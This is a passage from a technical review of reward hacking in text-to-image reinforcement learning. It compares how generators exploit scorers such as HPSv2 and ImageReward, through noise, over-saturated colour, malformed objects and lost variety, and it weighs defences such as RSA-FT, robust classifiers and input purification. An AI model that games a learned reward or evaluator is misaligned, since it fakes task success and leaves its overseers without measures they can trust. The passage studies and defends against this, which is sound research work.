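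The team trained separate copies on HPSv2, on the object detector Grounding DINO, and on ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. It trained a fourth copy on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together. During training, it tracked eight scorers, including DeQA, which rates image quality. The table shows the main results for the three single rewards on the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

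| Trained on | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, LAION aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colour |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPSv2, LAION aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPSv2, LAION aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |

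Each reward improved the scores most closely related to it and worsened others. Training on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still over-saturated.

PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, did not rise consistently under any reward. If training on HPSv2 had mainly exploited a weakness that HPSv2 and PickScore both inherited from CLIP, PickScore should have risen too.

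In the HPSv2 run, scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200, and the team plotted only the steps before that. If HPSv2's own score collapsed along with the others, this was a training failure rather than reward hacking.

Malformed objects appeared under every reward. They included distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues' benchmark results for the smaller model suggest that training mostly failed to remove malformed objects that the model already produced, although they treat these objects as a universal form of reward hacking. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the pictures, realism was 0.36 before training and between 0.41 and 0.48 after training on any of the four rewards. On EvalAlign, which measures how faithfully pictures follow reality, the score was 0.76 before training and between 0.76 and 0.78 afterwards.

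The evidence of damage is stronger for the 7-billion-parameter version. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that training this model on HPSv2 raised its aesthetic rating on WISE from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Its overall WISE score also fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.45. The larger model's pictures were much more realistic to begin with, so their realism had more room to fall.

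### Why some scores fall as others rise

Direct reward fine-tuning produces a similar split between scorers. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP's score alone. After 400 steps, CLIP's score had risen by 7.3% and that of ICT, another measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, by 6.2%. But the scores from two human-preference scorers, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

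Ba and colleagues propose two causes. One is that less accurate scorers are easier to exploit. On two datasets of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred image 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. Members of the team created ICT and one of the datasets, which may favour ICT. Accuracy on fixed images is also a weak guide to a scorer's usefulness as an optimisation target, as the searches guided by no-reference metrics showed.

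The other proposed cause is that prompts differ in how high a good picture can score. Ba and colleagues write the usual training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

where $R_k$ is the score from scorer $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $C$ is a constant meant as an upper limit for every prompt. They argue that using one limit for all prompts pushes some pictures past the highest score they can honestly reach. The constant itself can't cause this, because it disappears when the loss is differentiated. But the argument still holds in a simpler form: the loss never stops rewarding a higher score, even when no better picture exists for that prompt.

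Averages can hide such failures, since large gains on some pictures can outweigh losses on others. Ba and colleagues therefore also count the pictures that improve on every scorer. Even with their own training method, only 17.1% of pictures improved on all four scorers.

### Scorers that overlook malformed objects

Hong and colleagues then tested whether scorers can detect malformed objects. They assembled 202 pairs of images, with both images in a pair made for the same prompt. One image had been judged free of artefacts by people, and the other contained them. For each pair, a scorer received one point if it gave the clean image a higher score and half a point for a tie.

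| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

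With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 0.43 and 0.57. HPSv2 and DeQA were therefore no better than guessing. MANIQA and the LAION predictor fell below that range, so they tended to give the flawed image the higher score. A generator trained on either could raise its score by making more malformed objects, if this also holds for the images it produces.

MANIQA resisted attacks well in Antsiferova and colleagues' comparison, but resistance to small perturbations evidently doesn't help a metric detect a racket with a bent frame. Its developers built it to measure technical quality, such as sharpness, which an image of a malformed object can still have.

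The detector Grounding DINO and the language-model judge ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, they preferred the clean image about three times out of four, as did UnifiedReward, another language-model judge. A tie gives the generator no reason to favor the clean image during training, so these scorers would neither penalize nor reward most malformed objects.

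### Adding a reward for artefacts

ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks an existing multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of the answer "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question and left the model's weights unchanged. It started from a one-sentence prompt, ran the model on labelled images, collected the model's mistakes, and had a language model suggest revisions that might avoid them. It kept the prompts with which the model best predicted the labels, then repeated the process. One of the resulting prompts is an instruction to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

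This took only about 200 labelled images. If any of them also appear among the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is too high.

Hong and colleagues then repeated their training runs with ArtifactReward added. They also added it to T2I-R1, an existing training recipe that combines HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM and a question-answering model. The table gives WISE scores without and with ArtifactReward. The overall score is weighted 70% for match with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics.

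| Other rewards | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.4515 → 0.5760 | 0.3587 → 0.3799 | 0.4745 → 0.6605 | 0.4514 → 0.4881 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 → 0.5550 | 0.3293 → 0.3821 | 0.5170 → 0.6295 | 0.4689 → 0.4935 |
| ORM | 0.4750 → 0.5600 | 0.3703 → 0.3964 | 0.5800 → 0.6355 | 0.4852 → 0.5121 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 → 0.5765 | 0.3787 → 0.4009 | 0.5697 → 0.6470 | 0.5161 → 0.5225 |
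| T2I-R1 | 0.4945 → 0.5580 | 0.3916 → 0.4040 | 0.5925 → 0.6450 | 0.5157 → 0.5352 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons. The aesthetic rating fell whenever HPSv2 was among the rewards, and Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour. On EvalAlign, the 7B model trained on HPSv2 improved in faithfulness from 0.85 to 1.07. On a third benchmark, LMM4LMM, overall scores rose in nine of ten comparisons.

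Like ArtifactReward, the judges in these benchmarks are language models that take images as input. The gains could therefore partly reflect features that such models score highly but people don't care about. A test with human viewers would settle this, but the study reports none for the trained generators. ArtifactReward is also a learned scorer, so a generator trained on it for long enough might learn to exploit its weaknesses too.

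### Forms of exploit

The exploits reported so far take four main forms: fine noise and patterns, changes of colour and style, simplified or malformed content, and loss of variety. Several often appear together.

Noise and repeated patterns most resemble adversarial perturbations, although viewers can see them. In one experiment, *FAIL* (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters, by following HPSv3's gradient. According to *Reward Hacking Via Adversarial Imitation*, the software company Promptfoo's catalogue entry on the paper, the HPSv3 score reached 12.94 while the score on a separate benchmark, UniGen, dropped to 66.86. The pictures were severely over-saturated and had high-frequency noise, which varies sharply between neighbouring pixels. HPSv3's newer backbone did not prevent this.

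*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) reports that direct fine-tuning of SANA-Sprint, a generator that needs only a few denoising steps, produced drastic artefacts, and attributes much of the rise in reward to these artefacts. The fine-tuned generator also did worse on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains what the prompt asks for. Its score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 with one denoising step and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four.

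Excess detail is a milder version of the same problem. *GARDO* (2025), which proposes a defence, includes a comparison run that trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO. The model added unnecessary details, and its pictures looked worse as training continued.

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium on several rewards. The generators trained on human-preference scores often settled into a few recurring styles, colours or layouts. Classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, can also produce strong colour, but it can't explain this result because Liang and colleagues switched it off in all their experiments.

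A shift towards vivid colour is the hardest change to classify, because many people like vivid pictures and it counts as reward hacking only once viewers stop liking it. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) trained Stable Diffusion v2 on ImageReward with a policy-gradient method. The fine-tuned generator's pictures tended to have fine detail, vivid colour and high contrast, and people preferred them to the original generator's 80.3% of the time.

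Generators often simplify image content when the reward checks for particular objects. Liang and colleagues raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.20 to 0.98, but training on GenEval alone often simplified or removed backgrounds, though the objects could still be correct. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward brought back richer scenes, but the shortcuts could return if training continued long enough.

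*Reward Score Matching* (2026) also notes that GenEval favours simple, unambiguous images that its detector can easily recognise. In the paper's experiments, PickScore fell slightly late in training while CLIPScore rose. The paper takes the rise as evidence that the GenEval gains did not come from reward hacking. But CLIPScore, like GenEval, measures how well an image matches its prompt. A plain picture of the right objects could score well on both, so the rise in CLIPScore can't show whether the pictures became duller.

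Training on a preference score doesn't always produce malformed objects. *DiT-Air* (2025) used HPSv2's gradient to fine-tune a generator on the 2,000 prompts where the generator scored lowest, and stopped training early because HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor pictures. The fine-tuned generator made fewer structural errors than before and matched prompts better. HPSv2 was no better than guessing at spotting artefacts in Hong and colleagues' pairs of flawed and clean images, but it may respond more strongly to other differences between the images in that setting.

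A generator's output can become less varied even as individual pictures improve. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues measured one kind of variety by comparing the skin tones in generated pictures of people with an equal split among four categories. A score of 0 means an equal split, and about 0.87 means that everyone has the same skin tone. Training on ImageReward raised the score from 0.567 to 0.659, although viewers preferred the individual pictures.

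*Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes loss of variety together with repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. It attributes these problems to the usual practice of giving every denoising step the same reward, computed from the finished picture. This may contribute in diffusion models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Janus-Pro has no denoising steps and its pictures also became less varied when Hong and colleagues trained it on Grounding DINO or ORM.

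### Does following the gradient produce more noise?

Direct reward fine-tuning is likely to produce more noise than policy-gradient fine-tuning because it uses the same pixel gradient as an adversarial attack. Random faint patterns barely change a learned score, so the sampling that policy-gradient fine-tuning relies on would rarely reveal which patterns raise it.

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues tested both approaches by training Stable Diffusion v2 with five methods, using the same scorer, ImageReward, and the same 1.5 million prompts. Two of the methods, ReFL and DRaFT, follow the scorer's gradient. RAFT trains the generator on its own highest-scoring pictures. Reward-weighted training uses pictures from the original generator and gives more weight to those with higher scores. The fifth is the team's own policy-gradient method.

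For the human comparison, the team used 400 prompts and showed each pair of pictures to five people. The table gives average scores on prompts from real users.

| Method | Follows the scorer's gradient | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
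| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL achieved by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it fourth. ReFL and DRaFT often produced over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suggest that methods with direct access to the scorer's gradient are more prone to reward hacking.

The comparison between DRaFT and the policy-gradient method is the most useful because their ImageReward scores were almost equal, so a higher score alone can't explain DRaFT's noise. It may explain ReFL's noise, since ReFL's score rose much more than the others did.

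However, the training set-ups differed in other ways. Unlike DRaFT, the policy-gradient method included the original denoising loss on 12 million captioned images, which helps keep the generator close to ordinary pictures. The policy-gradient team had selected these images with the LAION predictor, which may explain part of their method's higher aesthetic score. When they removed the denoising loss, their method's pictures became grainy and less realistic too. Their example is a portrait of a worker, a kind of prompt they used to test skin-tone diversity, so the reward in that run may not have been ImageReward.

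This difference can't explain ReFL's noise in the same way, because ReFL also trained on these images. But the balance between the reward and the denoising loss may have differed, and learning rates and batch sizes also varied between methods.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a second comparison with a fixed scorer. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score with AlignProp, which follows the scorer's gradient, and with DDPO, which doesn't. For a fair comparison, they looked at pictures from each method with an aesthetic score of about 7. Each method produced pictures that resembled one another in style, background and sunlight, and the researchers did not single out noise as a problem with either method.

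They also trained DDPO with 100 updates per round of sampling instead of 2. The score rose faster, but reward hacking became worse, as measured by other scorers. The number of updates per round can therefore affect reward hacking even when a method never uses the scorer's gradient.

The two studies reach different conclusions about how much the training method matters, but they used different scorers and neither measured noise directly. A decisive test would use the same generator, scorer and penalties for both methods, compare pictures with equal scores, and measure their fine detail and viewers' preferences. No published experiment appears to do all of this.

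Experiments with image compression show that policy-gradient training can teach a generator to add noise when the reward favors it. Black and colleagues used DDPO to reward images with large JPEG files, and the generator learned to add high-frequency noise and sharp edges. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT with a similar reward, based on how much compression changed the picture, which also produced strong fine texture. With excessive training, an octopus gained extra arms. When the reward was reversed, both methods produced smooth pictures with plain backgrounds.

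When the reward is JPEG file size, random sampling soon finds noisy pictures with higher rewards, because almost any noise makes the file larger. ImageReward and similar learned scorers may respond strongly only to particular patterns, which random sampling is unlikely to find, whereas following the scorer's gradient leads to them at once. If so, direct fine-tuning is better at finding patterns specific to one scorer, though both methods can find noise that the reward favours more generally.

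The same advantage may not apply to other exploits. *FAIL* also trained FLUX.1-dev against a discriminator, a network that learns during training to tell generated pictures from good examples. Promptfoo reports that the policy-gradient version collapsed after about 450 steps without enough regularisation, while the version that followed the discriminator's gradient remained stable for more than 2,000. Because the discriminator kept changing, this result doesn't show how either method would behave with a fixed scorer.

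## Direct tests of the link between fragile scorers and reward hacking

If reward hacking works like an adversarial attack, a generator's pictures should get worse as training makes their scores easier to attack. Kim and Sim tested this prediction by training a generator on HPSv2's scores and measuring how fragile those scores were during training. They then designed a training method, RSA-FT, that steers the generator away from pictures with fragile scores.

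### Measuring reward sharpness

For a scorer $f$, Kim and Sim define reward sharpness as the average drop in score under the worst small change to each image:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[f(x) - \min_{\lVert d\rVert \le \rho} f(x+d)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ limits the total size of the change, measured as in the attacks on DreamSim. Finding the worst change exactly would take a long search, so they take a single step straight down the gradient $g = \nabla_x f(x)$:

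$$S \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(x) - f\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)\right]$$

For a small $\rho$, the linear formula gives a drop of $\rho\lVert g\rVert$, so sharpness is proportional to the length of the gradient. An attacker could therefore easily raise the score of an image with high sharpness.

The estimate is misleading at the very top of a narrow peak, because the gradient there is zero. A single step barely lowers the score, even though a slightly different image might score much lower.

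Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked HPSv2's sharpness throughout the run. They had no human ratings of the generated images, so they used PickScore and ImageReward as substitutes. Both scores tended to be lower when sharpness was higher, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. They conclude that HPSv2 is least reliable where it is sharpest, and that training drives the generator into those regions.

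The correlations are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one affects the other. The number of completed training steps might predict PickScore just as well as sharpness does. Comparing different pictures from the same point in training would remove the drift, but Kim and Sim don't report such a comparison.

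PickScore is also a problematic substitute for human judges here. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that PickScore gives higher scores to dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. A model trained on HPSv2 produced very bright lighting, intricate detail and vivid colour. PickScore could therefore fall during training on HPSv2 because the two scorers reward opposite styles, even if the pictures contain no adversarial pattern.

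In a footnote, Kim and Sim explain that they kept the single-step estimate because it correlated best with the other scorers. Choosing a measure for its correlation tends to make that correlation look stronger than it would in a new experiment.

Research on language models gives the idea some independent support. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived a link between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the solution that training reaches. They also found that gradient size correlated with the reward model's accuracy during training, and that keeping the gradient small led to answers that a GPT model rated higher.

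*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports contrary evidence from models that score the steps of a language model's reasoning. It searches for strings of text that raise those scores. For one such model, the high-scoring region around a 100-token optimised string was 2.2 times as large as the region around random text. Part of the difference may reflect the higher score at the centre, since the study measures volume under the reward surface. But an exploit can evidently sit on a broad plateau, where a test for sharpness might miss it.

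### Training on the lowest nearby score

RSA-FT leaves the scorer unchanged. Instead of the picture's own score, the generator trains on the lowest score found nearby:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,z}\Big[\min_{\lVert d\rVert \le \rho} f\big(G_\theta(z,c)+d,\,c\big)\Big]$$

A picture that scores well only because of a precise pattern loses much of its reward under this rule, while one that scores well throughout its neighbourhood keeps it. By the linear formula, the new reward is approximately

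$$f(x) - \rho\,\lVert \nabla_x f(x)\rVert$$

so the method penalises long gradients, much as Ackermann and colleagues do for language models. Kim and Sim compare it to randomised smoothing, which scores many noisy copies of an image, but they use the worst nearby image instead of an average.

The method also looks for a low score near the generator's weights. A small change to the weights alters the picture in ways that the generator can easily produce, such as a shift in colour or shape, whereas a direct change to the pixels can produce any faint pattern. Each update has four steps:

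1. Generate a picture and compute the gradient of its score with respect to the pixels and the weights.
2. Compute a small pixel change $\delta$ that lowers the score, with total size $\rho$.
3. Compute a small weight change $\epsilon$ that lowers the score, with total size $\rho_\omega$.
4. Score the picture with both changes applied, and use the gradient of that score to update the original weights.

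The generator trains on $f(G_{\theta+\epsilon}(z,c)+\delta,\,c)$. Kim and Sim treat $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ as fixed when they compute the final gradient, so they don't have to differentiate through the search for the worst case.

They added RSA-FT to four direct fine-tuning methods, all using HPSv2 as the reward. DRaFT-LV is a version of DRaFT that combines the last step's gradient over several noisy copies of the image. DRTune sends the gradient through a tenth of the denoising steps. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from HPD, the dataset used to train HPSv2. Each cell gives the score on HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, followed by PickScore. Before fine-tuning, the generator scored 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore.

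| Method | Unmodified | Pixel change only | Weight change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 / 20.67 | 27.30 / 20.82 | 27.83 / 20.78 | 28.28 / 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 / 20.21 | 30.98 / 21.22 | 31.56 / 21.43 | 32.02 / 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 / 21.96 | 35.67 / 22.01 | 35.77 / 22.01 | 35.81 / 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 / 21.91 | 35.09 / 21.83 | 34.81 / 21.83 | 35.57 / 21.92 |

Using both changes together gave the best scores with every method. AlignProp gained the most, and its ImageReward score also rose, from 0.032 to 0.528. With DRTune, either change alone lowered PickScore, and the weight change alone also lowered HPSv2.1, although Kim and Sim state that each change helps on its own.

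It is less clear that these gains come from preventing reward hacking. A generator that hacks its reward should score highly on it, but unmodified AlignProp had raised HPSv2.1 by only 1.36 points, compared with 11.38 for ReFL, so AlignProp's main problem seems to have been that it barely learned. A smoother gradient could help because it points in similar directions for different pictures, which would fit Kim and Sim's explanation. It could also help just by stabilizing training, which would have little to do with reward hacking.

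The ReFL results raise a similar doubt because, by the study's measures, there was little reward hacking for RSA-FT to remove. Without RSA-FT, ReFL reached one of the highest HPSv2.1 scores in the table and also raised PickScore and ImageReward well above their starting values.

The pixel change is also puzzlingly small. Kim and Sim set $\rho$ to 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 512 by 512 pixel image, each colour value moves by about 0.003 of one brightness step, far too little for an ordinary image file to record. Yet this change alone improved AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score by about six points. Perhaps the code measures size differently from the formula, or AlignProp's results vary a lot between runs. The ablation lists unmodified AlignProp at 25.12 instead of 24.93, and Kim and Sim don't report the spread over repeated runs.

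The gains were smaller on larger generators. With Stable Diffusion 3, unmodified DRTune raised HPSv2.1 from 30.48 to 31.31 but lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33, a small split of the kind the hypothesis predicts. RSA-FT raised HPSv2.1 to 31.86 and left PickScore almost unchanged at 22.41. Kim and Sim also found small gains with FLUX.1-dev and when they trained on several scorers at once.

RSA-FT doesn't work simply by keeping the generator close to its original state. The researchers used FID, a distance between two sets of images, to compare each generator's pictures with those of the original generator. Adding RSA-FT cut this distance from 76.36 to 48.70 for ReFL but increased it from 88.82 to 92.92 for DRTune.

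Seventeen people compared pictures from versions of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 trained with and without RSA-FT. Kim and Sim report that participants preferred the RSA-FT pictures for their looks in 57% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the generator and the training method, and for their match with the prompt in 57% to 68%. They describe this as supporting evidence because the study was too small for firm conclusions. The study didn't include Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator they used to measure sharpness. They also don't report whether RSA-FT lowered the sharpness of the scores, which would show whether it works for the reason they give.

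### Making the scorer itself robust

A more direct test is to change how robust the scorer is, keep the generator fixed, and see whether the pictures improve. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) did this with an image classifier in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. Kim and Sim cite the result as a precedent.

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model towards a chosen class, such as "hen", without training it further. At each denoising step $t$, the sampler adds a multiple of the gradient

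$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t,t)$$

which is the direction in which the classifier becomes more confident that the half-finished picture $x_t$ belongs to class $y$. Kawar and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes a classifier's answers accurate but gives little control over its gradients. Following them can then add adversarial noise instead of the features of a hen.

They trained a new classifier on ImageNet pictures with varying amounts of random noise, like those it would see during generation. Before each training step, an attack changed the noisy picture to make the classifier give the wrong answer. The attack could take up to seven steps and change the picture by at most 0.5 in total, and it stopped as soon as it succeeded. Without early stopping, noise and a full attack together could have overwhelmed the classifier at the start of training.

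A classifier trained this way tends to have gradients that people can interpret. When the team used each classifier to push a picture towards a different class, the robust one added more recognisable features of that class and less noise.

The pictures improved modestly with the robust classifier. FID against real photographs was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. From the ordinary classifier to the robust one, the share of generated pictures that resembled real ones rose from 0.78 to 0.82, but the share of real pictures within the generator's range fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

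The team also surveyed people on 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same class and random seed. Respondents preferred the robust classifier's picture in 40.4% of the 5,018 answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and had no preference in the rest.

This experiment avoids the problem of drift during training, and its main evidence comes from people. However, Kawar and colleagues used each classifier at its own best guidance strength, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Stronger guidance usually produces more realistic but less varied pictures, the same pattern they found, so it may explain part of the difference. But the ordinary classifier had also trained on noisy pictures, which already makes gradients somewhat more meaningful, so the gap might have been larger with a classifier trained only on clean pictures.

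In an earlier experiment, reported in *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) searched the latent space of BigGAN, a generator that turns a vector into a picture in a single pass. They started from a picture of a dog and maximised CLIP's score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours. The search behaved like an adversarial attack even though it could only produce BigGAN's pictures.

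They then replaced the score with its average over copies of the picture that were randomly shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered. The same search now turned the dog into a white cat. Maximising this average raised the ordinary CLIP score by a similar amount, but maximising the ordinary score did not raise the average to match. Unlike the real gain, the false one therefore depended on the exact picture. This is a single example, but it shows the link more clearly than the sharpness correlations do.

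*CLIPAG* (2023) instead used adversarial training to make CLIP's image encoder robust. The new encoder improved the results of existing methods that use CLIP to generate or restyle pictures. It could also produce recognisable pictures without a generator, by adjusting pixels directly. However, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* notes that these pictures are often unrealistic and that the method relies heavily on scoring several altered views of each picture at once. Robustness makes the encoder's gradient more meaningful, but doesn't fully replace a generator.

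Kim and Sim consider it impractical to train an equally robust preference reward model, because adversarial training needs large models and a lot of labelled data. So they changed how the generator uses the scorer.

### Telling an adversarial exploit from an exploited taste

A generator can raise its score without making better images in two ways. An adversarial exploit uses a pattern that affects the scorer but means nothing to people. An exploited taste exaggerates a feature that people can see and often like, such as vivid colour, beyond what they would want. Smoothing or hardening a scorer should help against adversarial exploits but may have no effect on exploited tastes.

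Three signs can help to separate them. The most useful is whether the gain survives a slight blur or mild compression. Let $x$ be the original generator's picture, $x'$ the fine-tuned generator's picture from the same prompt and starting noise, and $B$ the blur. The share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{f(B(x')) - f(B(x))}{f(x') - f(x)}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the score by 5 points, but after both pictures are blurred their scores differ by only 1 point. Only a fifth of the gain has survived, which suggests an adversarial exploit. A gain from saturated colours would survive almost completely. Blur also removes real detail, so the test can mislead when the fine-tuned picture is better because it is sharper. A fair test would include genuinely sharper pictures for comparison.

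A gain on one scorer that doesn't transfer to others also suggests an adversarial exploit, but this test is unreliable. HPSv2 and PickScore rate brightness and detail differently, so a gain from exploiting the way one scorer rates these qualities can also fail to transfer. An adversarial exploit could also transfer between scorers that share a backbone.

Transfer can also change during training. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP's score alone, that score had risen by 3.40% after 200 steps, while the score from the preference scorer HPS had barely moved. By step 300, the HPS score had fallen by 2.58%, so a check early in training would have missed the conflict.

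The remaining sign is whether people can see what raised the score. They may notice that a picture is noisy without knowing whether the noise raised its score, so the best test would be to remove the visible feature and score the picture again.

The table applies these signs to published results. The last column is an inference from those results that the researchers did not make themselves.

| Optimisation | Does the gain survive small alterations? | Other scorers | Visible cause | Likely kind |
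|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog picture optimised towards "cat" on CLIP (Liu, Gong and colleagues) | Largely not | Not reported | None, only a slight colour change | Adversarial exploit |
| Super-resolution networks trained on no-reference metrics (Kashkarov and colleagues) | Not reported | LPIPS and PieAPP got worse | Coloured dots and faint patterns | Probably adversarial |
| SANA-Sprint fine-tuned directly on a reward (*Noise Hypernetworks*) | Not reported | GenEval fell | Drastic artefacts | Unclear |
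| Generator trained on CLIP alone (Ba and colleagues) | Not reported | ICT rose, HPS and HP fell | Not described | Unclear |
| Janus-Pro trained on HPSv2 (Hong and colleagues) | Not reported | LAION score rose, PickScore did not rise consistently | Saturated colour | Exploited taste |
| Generator trained to make a classifier answer "cat" (Clark and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Cat-like texture | Exploited taste for texture |

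Only the search with a frozen generator clearly looks like an adversarial attack. In every case where researchers described the pictures from a fine-tuned generator, the changes were visible, and some of those changes are easy to connect with what the scorer measures. *E-GRPO* (2026) reports that policy-gradient training on HPS alone produced over-saturated pictures. Adding CLIP as a second reward helped, but some pictures still contained human faces that the prompt hadn't asked for, including a picture whose prompt described a jellyfish asleep in a space station.

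Visible noise is harder to classify. It may contain a precise pattern that only one scorer responds to, or many scorers may score it as fine texture. Some of it may be left over from the randomness that policy-gradient methods add during sampling. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an analysis in which reward models may score this leftover noise as detail.

The training method can affect which kind of exploit appears, even when the scorer is the same. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) trained a two-step generator to make pictures of a bullfinch match words such as "red" and "Picasso", as scored by CLIP. When the gradient passed through only the last step, the bird stayed the same but its fine detail changed, with red shadows, cubic shapes and patchy textures. The paper calls these changes adversarial artefacts, although they are easy to see.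 When the gradient passed through both steps, the result was a crude exaggeration in which the generator coloured everything red.

Several measurements could settle how much of reward hacking is adversarial, and no published study appears to report them for a fine-tuned text-to-image generator:

- the share of the score gain that survives a slight blur or compression, compared with honestly sharpened pictures
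- the correlation between reward sharpness and human ratings among pictures from the same point in training
- the gain from a standard attack, at a fixed perturbation budget, on pictures made before and after fine-tuning
- the amount of reward hacking when the same generator trains on several scorers that differ in how easily they can be attacked

The last of these would test the link most directly, but researchers would first have to standardise the scores, because multiplying a scorer's output by ten makes it ten times as sharp without changing how it ranks pictures. They would also need to compare generators after equal gains in standardised score and ask people to judge the pictures, since another scorer could share the weakness under test.

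## Defences tested on quality metrics

A robust image quality metric gives nearly the same score after an invisible change to an image, but a lower score when the image visibly gets worse. Some defences process the image before the metric scores it, some change the metric's training or design, and some combine its scores for many noisy copies of the image.

A defence can look much stronger than it is if the attacker doesn't know about it. In a fixed attack, researchers compute the perturbation against the undefended metric and only then add the defence. In an adaptive attack, they compute the perturbation with knowledge of the defence, usually by following the gradient through it.

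### Cleaning the image before scoring

Purification means processing an image before scoring it, to remove any perturbation. Most purification methods come from research on image classifiers, where slight blur does little harm. A quality metric should penalise blur, so a purifier that blurs the image replaces the scoring error caused by the perturbation with one caused by the blur.

Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, therefore judge a purifier $P$ on both the score and the picture. For an original image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, a good purifier makes this sum small:

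$$|f(P(x'))-f(x)| + \lambda\, D(P(x'),x)$$

Here $f$ is the metric, $D$ is a distance between images and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The formula is useful for comparing purifiers in a test, but a purifier can't minimise it directly in normal use because the original image isn't available.

The simplest purifiers mirror, rotate, crop or resize the image. An attack matches each pixel change to the gradient at that position, so moving the pattern disrupts the match. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which often includes much of the perturbation. Restoration networks such as Real-ESRGAN and MPRNet are meant to rebuild a clean picture. DiffPure adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation.

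DiffPure tends to blur the picture slightly. Gushchin and colleagues tried to correct this by sharpening its output or copying edges back from the attacked image. They also trained a three-layer network, the FCN filter, to undo an attack that shifts colours, since methods that remove noise don't help against it.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

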